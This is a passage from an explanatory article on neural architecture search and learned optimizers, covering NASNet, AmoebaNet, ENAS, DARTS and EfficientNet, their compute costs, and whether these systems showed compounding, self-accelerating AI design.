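# Neural Architecture Search and Learned Optimizers: Earlier Attempts at Machine-Designed AI

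## What were these systems meant to automate, and what would compounding have looked like?

Neural architecture search and learned optimizers both use a computer program to make design decisions about a neural network that an engineer would otherwise make by hand. Both belong to automated machine learning, or AutoML. Researchers had tried versions of the idea for decades, but it grew into a large field only after 2016, when a team at Google Brain used one neural network to design others. Over the next several years, Google researchers produced image-recognition networks designed by search (NASNet and EfficientNet), a trained network that acts as an optimizer (VeLO), and an optimizer that a search assembled from small pieces of code (Lion).

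In 2017 some journalists and commentators hoped that this work might let AI speed up its own development by designing AI. Some people now have the same hope for language models that write training code and run experiments. Judging the hope in either case requires knowing what the earlier systems took over from people and defining self-acceleration precisely enough to check it against the record.

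### What people fix and what training finds

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and outputs a score for each possible label. Training begins with random weights. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network, combines the errors into one number called the loss, and computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. These rates of change are called gradients.

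The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small constant:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. More elaborate optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients and use them to set a separate step size for each weight.

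Training finds only the weights. People choose the architecture, meaning the layers, the operation each layer performs and the connections between them. They also choose the optimizer, the data and numerical settings called hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the strength of measures against overfitting. These choices interact. A learning rate that suits one architecture can ruin the training of another, so engineers train a network, look at the result, change something and train again. Quoc Le, one of the Google Brain researchers behind the 2016 work, said of choosing an architecture, "We do it by intuition" (MIT Technology Review, *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*). The newsletter Import AI (2017) repeated "Grad Student Descent", the field's own joke about hyperparameters.

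Researchers compare designs on public datasets, three of which recur throughout this history. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as ship and frog. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Penn Treebank contains about a million words of newspaper text, used to train networks to predict the next word.

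### The three parts of a search

*What is neural architecture search?* (Li and Talwalkar, 2018) divides neural architecture search into three components, which are a search space, a method for exploring it and a method for evaluating the architectures found.

Suppose an engineer wants a four-layer network for sorting photographs, and each layer can be a filter covering three by three pixels, a filter covering five by five, or a pooling step that shrinks the image. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible networks, which make up the search space. The search strategy is the method for picking which network to try next. The choice can be random. An evolutionary strategy keeps the best few networks found so far and changes them one layer at a time, while a reinforcement-learning strategy trains a second network to generate candidates, using each candidate's score as the reward.

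The engineer then has to score the candidates. If training one network fully on the target photographs takes ten GPU-days (one graphics chip running for ten days), training all 81 takes 810. The engineer can instead train each candidate for an hour on tiny images, which takes under three and a half GPU-days in total, and give only the winner the full ten-day run. The smaller job is called a proxy task, and it relies on the assumption that the ranking on tiny images carries over to large ones. If the five-by-five filter is useless on tiny images but valuable on large ones, the search discards the best network, and nothing in the procedure reveals the loss.

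Real searches work the same way at a larger scale. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched on CIFAR-10 for a building block to transfer to a larger dataset. Proxies can also save time by cutting training short. Li and Talwalkar estimate that partial training takes about a tenth of the computation of full training, and that specialised shortcuts, such as sharing one set of weights among many candidates, take a hundredth to a thousandth.

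White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, write the whole problem in one line:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training: for a given architecture $a$, find the weights $w^*(a)$ with the lowest loss on the training examples. The left-hand side picks the architecture whose trained weights do best on validation examples, which are not used to train the weights. Because the training problem is nested inside the architecture search, evaluating one architecture accurately requires a complete training run, which is why these methods take so much compute. Learning an optimizer is a nested problem of the same kind, with the rule for changing weights in place of the architecture.

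The symbol $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, and the minimum is taken over $\mathcal{A}$ only, so no search strategy can return a design that the people who defined the space left out. Common spaces run from a few thousand architectures to more than 10<sup>20</sup>, according to White and colleagues. They describe a trade-off in which a small space full of hand-picked decisions makes a good network easy to find but a really new one unlikely, while a large space of primitive parts does the opposite. Google's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) compares its own narrowing of the space to building a house. The researchers fixed the large-scale structure in advance, which removed mistakes on the order of "putting the wall above the roof".

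### Where the idea came from

White and colleagues date architecture search to the late 1980s. Several of the early papers bred small networks with genetic algorithms, which copy, mutate and select candidate designs. In the 1990s Yoshua Bengio, later of the University of Montreal, was among those who looked for update rules that a machine could learn, the ancestors of today's learned optimizers. These early experiments did not rival what people could design. When Google's results came out, Bengio credited the improvement to faster computers and deep learning, as MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) reported. He added that the method still needed too much computing power to make replacing experts practical, even partly.

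Hyperparameter optimization had meanwhile become routine. In 2013, Auto-WEKA automatically chose a standard learning algorithm and tuned its settings. By 2017, Google had an internal service, Vizier, that its engineers said could handle hyperparameter tuning for all of Alphabet, Google's parent company. One research project on the capacity of recurrent networks used it to run millions of trials.

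Specialists differ a little on how much architecture search added to this. Li and Talwalkar treat it as a subproblem of hyperparameter optimization, with the number and kind of layers as the settings. White and colleagues agree that the two overlap, but stress that a network's wiring is a graph and that methods built for such graphs are often much more efficient than general tuners. Either way, by 2017 Google was already automating one part of the designer's job on a large scale, and architecture was the next part.

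### What Google promised and what the press heard

In January 2017 Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, asked a conference in Santa Clara, "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" On 17 May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML at I/O, the company's annual developer conference. The presentation took about a minute of a nearly two-hour keynote. Smith (2017), in *The Google I/O 2017 Keynote Live Blog*, logged the phrase "Learning to learn" at 1:19 p.m. and had moved on to digital pathology by 1:20.

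Pichai's written version, Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, contains the widely quoted sentence "it's possible for neural nets to design neural nets". Only a few people with doctorates could design networks, and he hoped that hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to do so within three to five years. The researchers' announcement of the same day was narrower still. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) described a controller network that proposes a "child" architecture, receives its score after training, and adjusts later proposals, repeating the process thousands of times. They noted that a ten-layer network can have about 10<sup>10</sup> candidates, which is the number given by ten options at each layer. At one GPU-hour each, trying them all would take a single chip more than a million years. They claimed accuracies "on par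 with" the best human designs on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank.

Pichai came closest to claiming acceleration when he wrote in an e-mail to MIT Technology Review, "It could accelerate the whole field". This leaves open whether AutoML would help improve AutoML itself. Google also had a commercial interest, since machine-learning experts were scarce and the company was trying to win cloud-computing customers from Amazon and Microsoft. When the magazine asked Le and his colleague Barret Zoph whether they were putting themselves out of a job, they laughed. Their experiments had used 800 graphics processors for weeks.

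Some of the press went further than Google had. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AutoML AI Won't Destroy The World (Yet)* opened with the singularity, the science-fiction moment when technological growth explodes, but then said that "self-optimizing" described the software better than "self-reinforcing". In October, The Next Web's *Google’s AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers who made* (2017) said the robot student had become "the self-replicating master", but a few paragraphs later said the singularity was not at hand. Its evidence was 82 percent accuracy at recognising images and 42 percent at locating several objects in one picture, a task on which human-designed software scored 39 percent. A network that labels photographs cannot design another network, so neither figure is evidence of self-replication. In December, a TechPowerUp editorial, *Onward to the Singularity*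 (2017), tied the same line of work to AI "capable of constant self-improvement".

Google's researchers were more modest about the results at the time. In *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) described the May findings as "constrained to small academic datasets" and gave that as their reason for moving on to ImageNet. Google remained ambitious about the longer term, and its review of the Brain team's year (Google, 2018) called the automation of machine learning "a fundamental capability" for any truly intelligent system. Nobody at Google seems to have promised a compounding loop, but such statements may help explain why readers came to expect one.

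### What compounding requires

Tom's Hardware correctly reasoned that if an AI can build a better AI, "then that next version can do the same". A gain compounds when it makes the next gain faster or larger, which requires the output of one round to improve the process that produces the next.

Imagine a laboratory where a round of search initially takes ten weeks. In the first case, each round makes the search process 20% faster. In the second, each round also speeds up the process, but the gain halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on. In the third, each round improves a product, such as an image classifier, by 20% but leaves the search process unchanged.

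| | Steady 20% gains in the process | Halving gains in the process | Gains in the product only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10.0 weeks | 10.0 weeks | 10.0 weeks |
| Round 2 | 8.3 weeks | 8.3 weeks | 10.0 weeks |
| Round 3 | 6.9 weeks | 7.6 weeks | 10.0 weeks |
| Round 4 | 5.8 weeks | 7.2 weeks | 10.0 weeks |
| Round 5 | 4.8 weeks | 7.0 weeks | 10.0 weeks |
| Speed of the process after round 5 | 2.49 times | 1.44 times | unchanged |

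Five successive gains of 20% multiply to about 2.5 (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49), and ten multiply to more than 6. If the gains continued, the rounds would shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of them would fit into sixty weeks, which is roughly the arithmetic behind talk of a singularity. A real laboratory would reach a minimum round length long before that, such as the time it takes to train a single network.

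In the halving series, by contrast, the product 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never passes about 1.46, however many rounds the laboratory runs, and a round never takes less than about 6.9 weeks. This is because the gains add up to only 40%, and a series of gains with a finite sum always has a finite product. Shrinking gains don't always hit a ceiling. Gains of 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on (20% divided by the number of the round) would increase the laboratory's speed without limit, but doubling it would take about twenty rounds. The two process columns are identical after round one and differ only in later rounds, so a first success gives little indication of which series the laboratory is following.

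The third column is the easiest to confuse with compounding. After five rounds the classifier is 2.5 times as good by the laboratory's measure, and a chart of its progress would look just like a chart of the first case. But the fifth round took as long as the first, because the classifier does not take part in the search and improving it does not make the search faster.

AutoML as Google described it in 2017 had a feedback loop, which may be part of what misled people. The scores of the child networks improved the controller's later proposals, but only within a single search, and the loop could only approach the best architecture in a space that people had already defined. For compounding, the search would have had to produce a better controller, a way to train the child networks with less compute, or a better search space, and the next search would have had to use it. Learned optimizers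 seem better suited to compounding, because a learned optimizer is itself a network whose job is to train networks, so it could in principle train its own successor.

Shorter search times would not be enough to show compounding, because faster chips and better search methods invented by people also shorten searches. Evidence of compounding has to show that a machine-made design was used in a later round of design, and that the round was faster or achieved more because of it.

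## How did architecture search work, and what did NASNet and EfficientNet achieve?

The method that Google publicised in 2017 comes from Zoph and Le (2016), *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. The paper starts from the fact that a variable-length string can describe a network's structure. A network that generates strings, like the decoders in machine-translation systems, can therefore generate descriptions of other networks. It then has to learn which descriptions are good.

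### A controller that writes strings

The string-writing network is the controller that Google's 2017 announcement mentioned. It is a small recurrent network, which produces one item at a time and uses each item as an input for the next. It describes an image classifier layer by layer. For each layer, it chooses a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chooses, for every earlier layer, whether that layer's output feeds directly into the current one (a skip connection). A ten-layer network therefore takes 30 choices about filters and 45 about connections.

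At each choice, the controller assigns a probability to every option and draws one at random according to those probabilities. When the string is complete, the program builds the child network it describes and trains it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on 45,000 of CIFAR-10's training photographs. Zoph and Le set the reward to the cube of the child's best accuracy on another 5,000 photographs during the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. The program then adjusts the controller's weights to make strings like the high-scoring ones more likely.

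That last step can't use ordinary gradients, because the choice between a 3-pixel and a 5-pixel filter is a jump, and the child's accuracy has no slope along it. Zoph and Le used the REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which needs only the rewards and the controller's own probabilities:

$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{k,t}$$

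Here $\theta$ is the controller's weights and $J$ is its expected reward. The controller writes $m$ strings in a batch, each with $T$ choices. $p_{k,t}$ is the probability the controller gave to its choice at position $t$ of string $k$, given the earlier choices in that string, and $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th child. Moving the weights along the gradient of the log-probability makes that choice more likely. The rule moves them in that direction by an amount proportional to $R_k - b$, where the baseline $b$ is a moving average of earlier rewards.

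The baseline makes the controller's updates less noisy. Suppose the controller gives a 3-pixel and a 5-pixel filter equal odds, draws the 5-pixel one, and the child earns a reward of 0.70 when recent children have averaged 0.75. Without a baseline, the rule multiplies the gradient by 0.70 and makes the 5-pixel filter a good deal more likely, although the child did worse than usual. With the baseline, the multiplier is −0.05 and the 5-pixel filter becomes slightly less likely. Over many samples, both versions move the controller in the same direction on average, but the version without a baseline is so noisy that it would need far more children, each of which takes hours to train.

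Even with the baseline, the search on CIFAR-10 needed to train 12,800 architectures. Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight children at a time, so 800 networks trained at once on 800 GPUs. The first children had six layers, and the number of layers increased by two after every 1,600 samples.

Zoph and Le intervened by hand at several points before reaching their final result. Their first search space, which had no way to shrink the image inside the network, produced a 15-layer network with a 5.50% error rate. Letting the controller choose strides (how far a filter moves between positions) enlarged the space but raised the error to 6.01%. Next, they placed two pooling layers at fixed positions, had the controller predict 13 layers, each standing for a block of three, and lowered the choices for filters per layer to 6, 12, 24 and 36. This search found a 39-layer network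 with 4.47% error. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which raised the number of weights from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%. They also used a small grid search, which tries every combination from short lists of values, to set the learning rate and a few other training settings.

The 3.65% error rate was lower than the 3.74% of DenseNet, a hand-designed network, by nine photographs in 10,000. But the same results table lists a newer DenseNet with 3.46% error and 25.6 million weights, so the best human design was both smaller and more accurate. Zoph and Le called the comparison inexact because the newer DenseNet saves weights with one-by-one filters, which their network did not use. That is a reasonable point about the search method, but anyone who only wanted the best classifier would have picked the newer DenseNet.

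The result on Penn Treebank was clearer. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the formula that a language network applies at each word, by choosing the operation at each node of a tree. The search tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible cells. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. The best cell reached 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier network in the comparison. Zoph and Le also put the cell into Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for a different cell. Without retuning, they gained 0.5 points on BLEU, a standard translation score, an improvement they described as "not huge".

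### NASNet: search for a part, then stack it

Running the same procedure on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, since ImageNet has about 25 times as many training photographs as CIFAR-10 and they are much larger. Successful hand-made networks tend to repeat one motif many times, so Zoph and colleagues had the controller design only the motif, which they called a cell, and stacked copies of it by hand. A cell doesn't depend on image size or network depth, so a cell found on 32-pixel photographs can be used in a network for 331-pixel ones.

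The controller designs two cells. The normal cell leaves the image at the same size, and the reduction cell halves its height and width. Every copy of a cell has the same structure but learns its own weights. People choose everything else: how many normal cells go between reduction cells, how many filters the first cell has, and the rule that the number of filters doubles whenever the image shrinks.

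Each cell receives two inputs, the outputs of the two cells before it, and consists of five blocks. To write a block, the controller makes five choices:

1. a first input, from the cell's two inputs and the outputs of earlier blocks
2. a second input, from the same set
3. an operation to apply to the first input
4. an operation to apply to the second input
5. a way to combine the two results, by adding them or by placing them side by side

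The list has 13 operations, including four kinds of pooling, two ordinary small filters, two filters split into a tall one and a wide one, and an "identity" operation that passes its input on unchanged. Zoph and colleagues chose them because they were common in published work on image networks.

In the first block of a cell with inputs A and B, the controller might choose B, then A, then a three-by-three separable filter for B, then three-by-three average pooling for A, and finally addition to combine the results. The pooling replaces each value in A with the average of its neighbourhood, and adding the result to the filtered B gives a new set of values, C. The second block can take its inputs from A, B and C, and by the fifth block there are six candidates. The cell's final output consists of the block outputs that no later block has used, placed side by side.

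The first block can take 2 × 2 × 13 × 13 × 2 = 1,352 forms. All five blocks together allow about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> strings for one cell, though many are duplicates, such as the same pair of inputs in the other order. The search trained 20,000 pairs of cells, each in a small network for 20 epochs, and then trained the best 250 fully to pick the best one. It kept the controller but replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimization, which was faster and more stable. Proximal policy optimization is a related rule that limits how far one update can move the controller.

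The winner, NASNet-A, makes heavy use of separable filters, which account for much of its efficiency. A channel is one grid of values, such as the red in a photograph or, deeper in the network, the output of one earlier filter. An ordinary filter processes a patch of the image across all channels at once. A separable filter first processes each channel by itself, then mixes the channels with one-by-one filters. Going from 64 channels to 64 with three-by-three filters takes 36,864 weights with ordinary filters and 4,672 with separable ones. People had invented separable filters and already used them in hand-designed networks such as Xception and MobileNet.

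The largest NASNet classified 82.7% of ImageNet images correctly on its first guess (top-1 accuracy, which all the ImageNet scores below use). This matched SENet, the most accurate hand-designed network at the time, with 44% less computation (23.8 billion multiply-adds per image instead of 42.3 billion). A multiply-add is a multiplication followed by an addition, and the total is a common measure of how much computation a network does. The mobile-sized NASNet scored 74.0% with 564 million multiply-adds, while MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two hand-designed networks that needed about the same computation, scored 70.6% and 70.9%. Zoph and colleagues also used NASNet as the first stage of an object detection system, which raised the score on COCO, a standard dataset for that task, from 39.1% to 43.1%.

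The largest version of NASNet reached an error of 2.40% on CIFAR-10, against 2.56% for the best hand-designed network. Both were trained with cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training picture. NASNet also benefited from ScheduledDropPath, a technique the team devised during the project that switches off random connections inside the cells, more often as training proceeds. Zoph and colleagues said it significantly improved the final results, but a later Google team measured its effect on ImageNet at only 0.3 percentage points. That is too little to explain NASNet's lead over MobileNet, but it isn't trivial in a field where records fell by a few tenths of a point.

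### What the searches cost

Published figures for the compute used by these two searches disagree, partly because of a unit error in the NASNet paper. Zoph and colleagues wrote that the 2016 search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, "resulting in 22,400 GPU-hours", and that their own used 500 GPUs for 4 days, or 2,000 GPU-hours. Those totals are GPU-days. The correct figures are 537,600 and 48,000 GPU-hours, so anyone who copies the printed ones understates the compute by a factor of 24.

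The reported number of chips also varies. The NASNet paper gives 500 GPUs in its main text and 450 in its appendix. Some later tables list 1,800 GPU-days, which is 450 GPUs for four days, while others list 2,000. For the 2016 search, one survey gives two weeks instead of 28 days, which would halve the total. The 28-day figure is more credible because Zoph and Le, who ran that search, also worked on NASNet. The best-supported figures are about 22,000 GPU-days for the first search and about 2,000 for NASNet's, a ratio of about eleven. NASNet's chips were newer, however, and Zoph and colleagues estimated the efficiency gain at about sevenfold after accounting for this.

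That gain came from the cell, a search-space idea that people came up with. The search was still far out of reach for most laboratories. It took 2,000 GPU-days, so a university group with eight GPUs would have needed more than eight months to run it once.

### Evolution in place of a controller

Another Google team, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), asked whether the controller was necessary. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, they used the NASNet search space but replaced reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method that fits in a few lines of code.

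The search begins by training and scoring a population of 100 networks with random cells. In each cycle, it draws 25 of them at random, takes the most accurate as the parent, and copies it with one random change. The change either replaces one operation with another (a five-by-five filter with average pooling, say) or reconnects an operation to a different input. The program trains and scores the child, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest network, however accurate it is, to keep the population at 100.

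The new idea was to remove the oldest network. Evolutionary searches had usually removed the worst member of the sample, which lets a strong network stay for the whole run. Real and colleagues conjectured that removing the oldest works better because training is noisy. A network that scores well once by luck could otherwise stay in the population and keep producing children. When the search removes every network after 100 cycles, an architecture survives only through descendants that also score well when trained from scratch. Real and colleagues supported this conjecture with an artificial search problem in which noise was the only difficulty, and the version with ageing did better there too.

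They ran evolution and reinforcement learning five times each, using the same code to build and train the candidate networks, and stopped every run at 20,000 networks. Both methods approached the same accuracy, but evolution got halfway to that accuracy in about half the time, and the networks it found needed fewer operations. The best one, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% on ImageNet at about the size of the largest NASNet, which had 82.7%. When the team enlarged AmoebaNet-A until they ran out of memory, to 469 million weights and 104 billion multiply-adds, it reached 83.9%, a record at the time.

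Each evolution run took 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. This total isn't directly comparable to NASNet's 2,000 because Real and colleagues used an older chip to train the same number of candidates. Their controlled comparison is a better guide, and in it evolution was at least as fast. The comparison mostly shows that a simple search strategy can replace a complicated one without loss. Zoph and colleagues had already noticed that even random sampling came fairly close in their search space, which raises the question of how much any of the strategies contributed.

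One variant, AmoebaNet-D, combined machine and human work. People continued the evolutionary process by hand and then optimised the result for training speed. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training a network on ImageNet.

### Sharing weights between candidates

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation needed for architecture search. Pham, Guan and colleagues pointed out that earlier searches spent most of their computation training each child network from random weights, only to measure its accuracy and discard the weights. Their method, ENAS, keeps the weights and shares them among all the child networks.

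The idea works because the candidates overlap. In the toy search from the previous section, a network had four layers with three possible operations at each, which makes 81 networks. One large network containing all the options needs only 12 sets of weights, one for each operation at each layer. Each candidate is a path through this network that uses four of the 12 sets. Each set belongs to 27 candidates, so a training step on one path improves parts of many others.

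ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, it freezes the controller and trains the shared weights for one pass through the training data, sampling one path from the controller at each step. In the second, it freezes the shared weights and updates the controller for about 2,000 steps, scoring each sampled path with those weights on a small batch of validation images. At the end, it samples several architectures from the controller, picks the one that scores best on one such batch, and trains it from scratch.

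The search ran on one consumer graphics card in less than 16 hours. On CIFAR-10, a search for NASNet-style cells took about half a day and found a network with 2.89% error, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet of similar size. Pham and colleagues reported a more than thousandfold reduction in GPU-hours. When they searched for a whole network, as Zoph and Le had done, the reduction was more than 50,000-fold, but their network's 3.87% error was slightly worse than Zoph and Le's 3.65%.

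Weight sharing changes what a candidate's score measures. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the search is not guaranteed to converge, and that no architecture can show its best performance while it shares weights, since the best one may need weights that don't suit the others. ENAS ranks candidates by how well they work with compromise weights, in the hope that the order stays roughly the same when each has its own. Proxy tasks also rely on rankings carrying over, but weight sharing requires a stronger form of that assumption.

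### Turning the choice into a dial

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, took a further step and got rid of the controller. Their method (the name stands for Differentiable Architecture Search) makes the choice of operation continuous, so that ordinary gradients can find it. At each connection in the cell, the network runs every operation on the menu and takes a weighted average of the results:

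$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

Each operation $o$ in the menu $\mathcal{O}$ has a number $\alpha_o$, and the fraction turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. If three operations all have the number zero, each gets a share of one third. If training moves the numbers to 1, 0 and −1, the shares become 67%, 24% and 9%. At the end, the search keeps only the operations with the largest shares.

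The $\alpha$ values define the architecture, and finding them is the nested problem from the previous section, in which every change to the architecture would require retraining the weights. Liu and colleagues avoid this by approximating the fully trained weights. Before each change to $\alpha$, they calculate where one training step would move the current weights and use the result instead. Skipping that step is faster but raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 2.76% to 3.00%. The weights and $\alpha$ also have to be learned from different data. When Liu and colleagues adjusted both together on all the data, the error rose to 3.56%, probably because the architecture had overfitted the training images.

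A single search took one day on one GPU. Liu and colleagues ran it four times and kept the best cell, so their table lists 4 GPU-days. Choosing among the four took another day, and training the winner for CIFAR-10 took a day and a half. For the mobile version of ImageNet, the final training took 12 days on one GPU, so by then training the network took more computation than finding it.

Liu and colleagues also retrained two of the older cells with their own training code and reran the ENAS search with its published code, so their figures are more comparable than those in the original papers.

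| System | Search strategy | GPU-days of search | CIFAR-10 error, as first published | CIFAR-10 error, as Liu and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | reinforcement learning | about 22,400 | 3.65% | not included |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 1,800 to 2,000 | 2.65% | 2.83% |
| AmoebaNet-A | evolution | 3,150 | 3.34% (without cutout) | 3.12% |
| ENAS | reinforcement learning, shared weights | about 0.5 | 2.89% | 2.91% |
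| DARTS | gradients on a mixture | 4 | 2.76% | 2.76% |

In the last column, DARTS and NASNet-A differ by seven test photographs out of 10,000, which is within the spread between repeated trainings of the same DARTS cell. The order was different on ImageNet, where the mobile DARTS network had an error of 26.7% and NASNet's had 26.0%. DARTS therefore roughly matched NASNet's accuracy while reducing the search computation by a factor of about 500, or about 2,000 if one counts a single run.

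Running a search with a thousandth of the computation improves the search process itself, which is the kind of gain that compounding needs. People made this improvement. Hieu Pham and Melody Guan, with Zoph, Le and Jeff Dean, worked out how to share the weights, and they credited earlier human work on transferring weights between tasks. Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang devised the continuous version. The image classifiers found by machine search played no part in either invention.

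### EfficientNet: a small network from a search

By 2019 the most accurate ImageNet models had become very large. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) aimed for the same accuracy with less computation by searching for a small network and then using a rule to make it bigger.

The search built on MnasNet, an earlier project with Tan as first author that looked for networks to run on phones. MnasNet's score combined a network's accuracy with its latency, the time it takes to process an image. For EfficientNet, Tan and Le kept MnasNet's search space but replaced latency with the number of operations, since they had no particular device in mind. The search maximised

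$$ACC(m)\times\left[\frac{FLOPS(m)}{T}\right]^{w}$$

where $ACC(m)$ is the accuracy of a candidate $m$, $FLOPS(m)$ is its operation count, the target $T$ is 400 million, and $w$ is −0.07. The exponent sets the exchange rate between accuracy and computation. A network with twice the target count has its accuracy multiplied by 2<sup>−0.07</sup>, or about 0.95. To tie with a 76% network that is exactly on target, it would need an accuracy of almost 80%.

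The winner, EfficientNet-B0, has 5.3 million weights, takes 390 million operations per image and scores 77.1% on ImageNet. ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network, scores 76.0% with about 11 times as many operations. B0 consists mostly of a building block that people had designed for MobileNetV2, with an addition from SENet that strengthens some channels and weakens others depending on the image. The search determined how to arrange these blocks, including where to use 3×3 and where to use 5×5 filters.

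### The scaling rule

Engineers usually enlarged a network by adding layers (depth), adding channels to each layer (width), or feeding in larger images (resolution). Tan and Le found that increasing any one of these alone improves accuracy at first, but accuracy levels off at around 80%. They also found that the three depend on each other. A larger image needs more layers, so that filters in the last layers still cover enough of the picture, and more channels to capture the finer detail.

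Their rule, compound scaling, increases all three at once. One number, $\varphi$, expresses how much more computation is available:

$$\text{depth}=\alpha^{\varphi},\qquad \text{width}=\beta^{\varphi},\qquad \text{resolution}=\gamma^{\varphi},\qquad \alpha\cdot\beta^2\cdot\gamma^2\approx 2$$

$\beta$ and $\gamma$ are squared because doubling the channels, or the height and width of the image, quadruples the number of operations. Doubling the channels has this effect because each layer then has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Doubling the number of layers only doubles the operations, so $\alpha$ is not squared. With the product fixed near 2, each increase of $\varphi$ by one roughly doubles the number of operations. Tan and Le tried a small grid of values on B0 and settled on $\alpha$ = 1.2, $\beta$ = 1.1 and $\gamma$ = 1.15.

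Scaling B0 up by one step increases its depth from 18 layers to 18 × 1.2 = 21.6, widens a 320-channel stage to 352 channels, and enlarges the image from 224 pixels on a side to about 258. This multiplies the number of operations by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.92, from 390 million to about 750 million. Layers come in whole numbers, so the real network differs slightly from the formula. EfficientNet-B1 uses 700 million operations and reaches 79.1% accuracy, two points above B0.

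Tan and Le continued up to B7, which takes 37 billion operations, about 95 times as many as B0 and roughly what seven such steps would give. B7 scored 84.3%. The gains shrank as the models grew. The first step raised accuracy by two points and added 0.3 billion operations, while the last, from B6 to B7, raised it by 0.3 points and added 18 billion.

The paper's main comparison is with GPipe, which had the same 84.3% accuracy. B7 has 66 million weights, 8.4 times fewer than GPipe's 557 million, and it labelled an image in 3.1 seconds on one processor core, compared with GPipe's 19. GPipe was an enlarged AmoebaNet, as Real and colleagues mention in a footnote, so a machine-found architecture already held the record that EfficientNet matched. EfficientNet-B4 scored 82.9% with 4.2 billion operations, while the largest NASNet scored 82.7% with about 24 billion.

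### How much of EfficientNet came from the search?

Tan and Le credit the gains to better architectures, better scaling and better training settings chosen for EfficientNet. They don't say how much each contributed, but two of their experiments isolate the effect of the scaling rule.

"EfficientNet: Rethinking Model Scaling for Convolutional Neural Networks" compared four ways of enlarging its B0 network to about 1.8 billion operations. Increasing only the depth, width or resolution gave between 78.9% and 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The compound rule, which increases all three together, gave 81.1%, about two points more. The search does not explain this gain, since all four networks started from B0.

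In the other, they applied the rule to networks that people had designed. With four times the computation, ResNet-50 went from 76.0% to 78.8%, compared with 78.1% from adding layers alone. MobileNetV2 reached 77.4%, compared with 76.8% from adding layers alone. The rule improved both networks, but less than it improved B0.

The starting network also matters. The enlarged ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy with 16.7 billion operations, and EfficientNet-B1 did slightly better with 0.7 billion. Much of that gap must come from the small separable-style blocks, which people had invented and which ResNet lacks. MobileNetV2 is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of block. Enlarged to 1.3 billion operations, it reached 77.4%, while EfficientNet-B2 reached 80.1% with 1.0 billion. That gap of almost three points comes from some combination of the searched arrangement, the SENet addition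 and the training settings, and the paper has no experiment that separates them.

The training settings included some machine-made parts. An earlier Google search had found AutoAugment, a recipe for distorting the training photographs to make them more varied. Another Google search had arrived at the activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input, though people had also proposed it. So by 2019 the products of one search were going into the products of another, which is closer to a chain than anything Google had shown in 2017. These parts made the finished classifier more accurate, but they did not make the designer of the next search any faster.

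## Did the search find the good architectures, or did the people who drew up the choices?

A searched network can beat hand-designed ones because the search picked well, or because people filled the search space with such good networks that almost any pick would have won. To separate these explanations, researchers can use a random baseline, drawing architectures from the same space by chance and training them in the same way. If the random picks do about as well, most of the credit belongs to the people who defined the space, and searching it again will bring little further improvement.

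Zoph and colleagues compared random search with their controller for NASNet and described the result in two ways that seem to conflict. They wrote that random search was "slightly worse" on CIFAR-10, and took this as a sign that they had constructed the search space well. Later in the paper they reported that the controller's best network beat the best random one by more than a percentage point. That is a large gap on CIFAR-10, where NASNet's whole lead over the best hand-designed network was 0.16 points.

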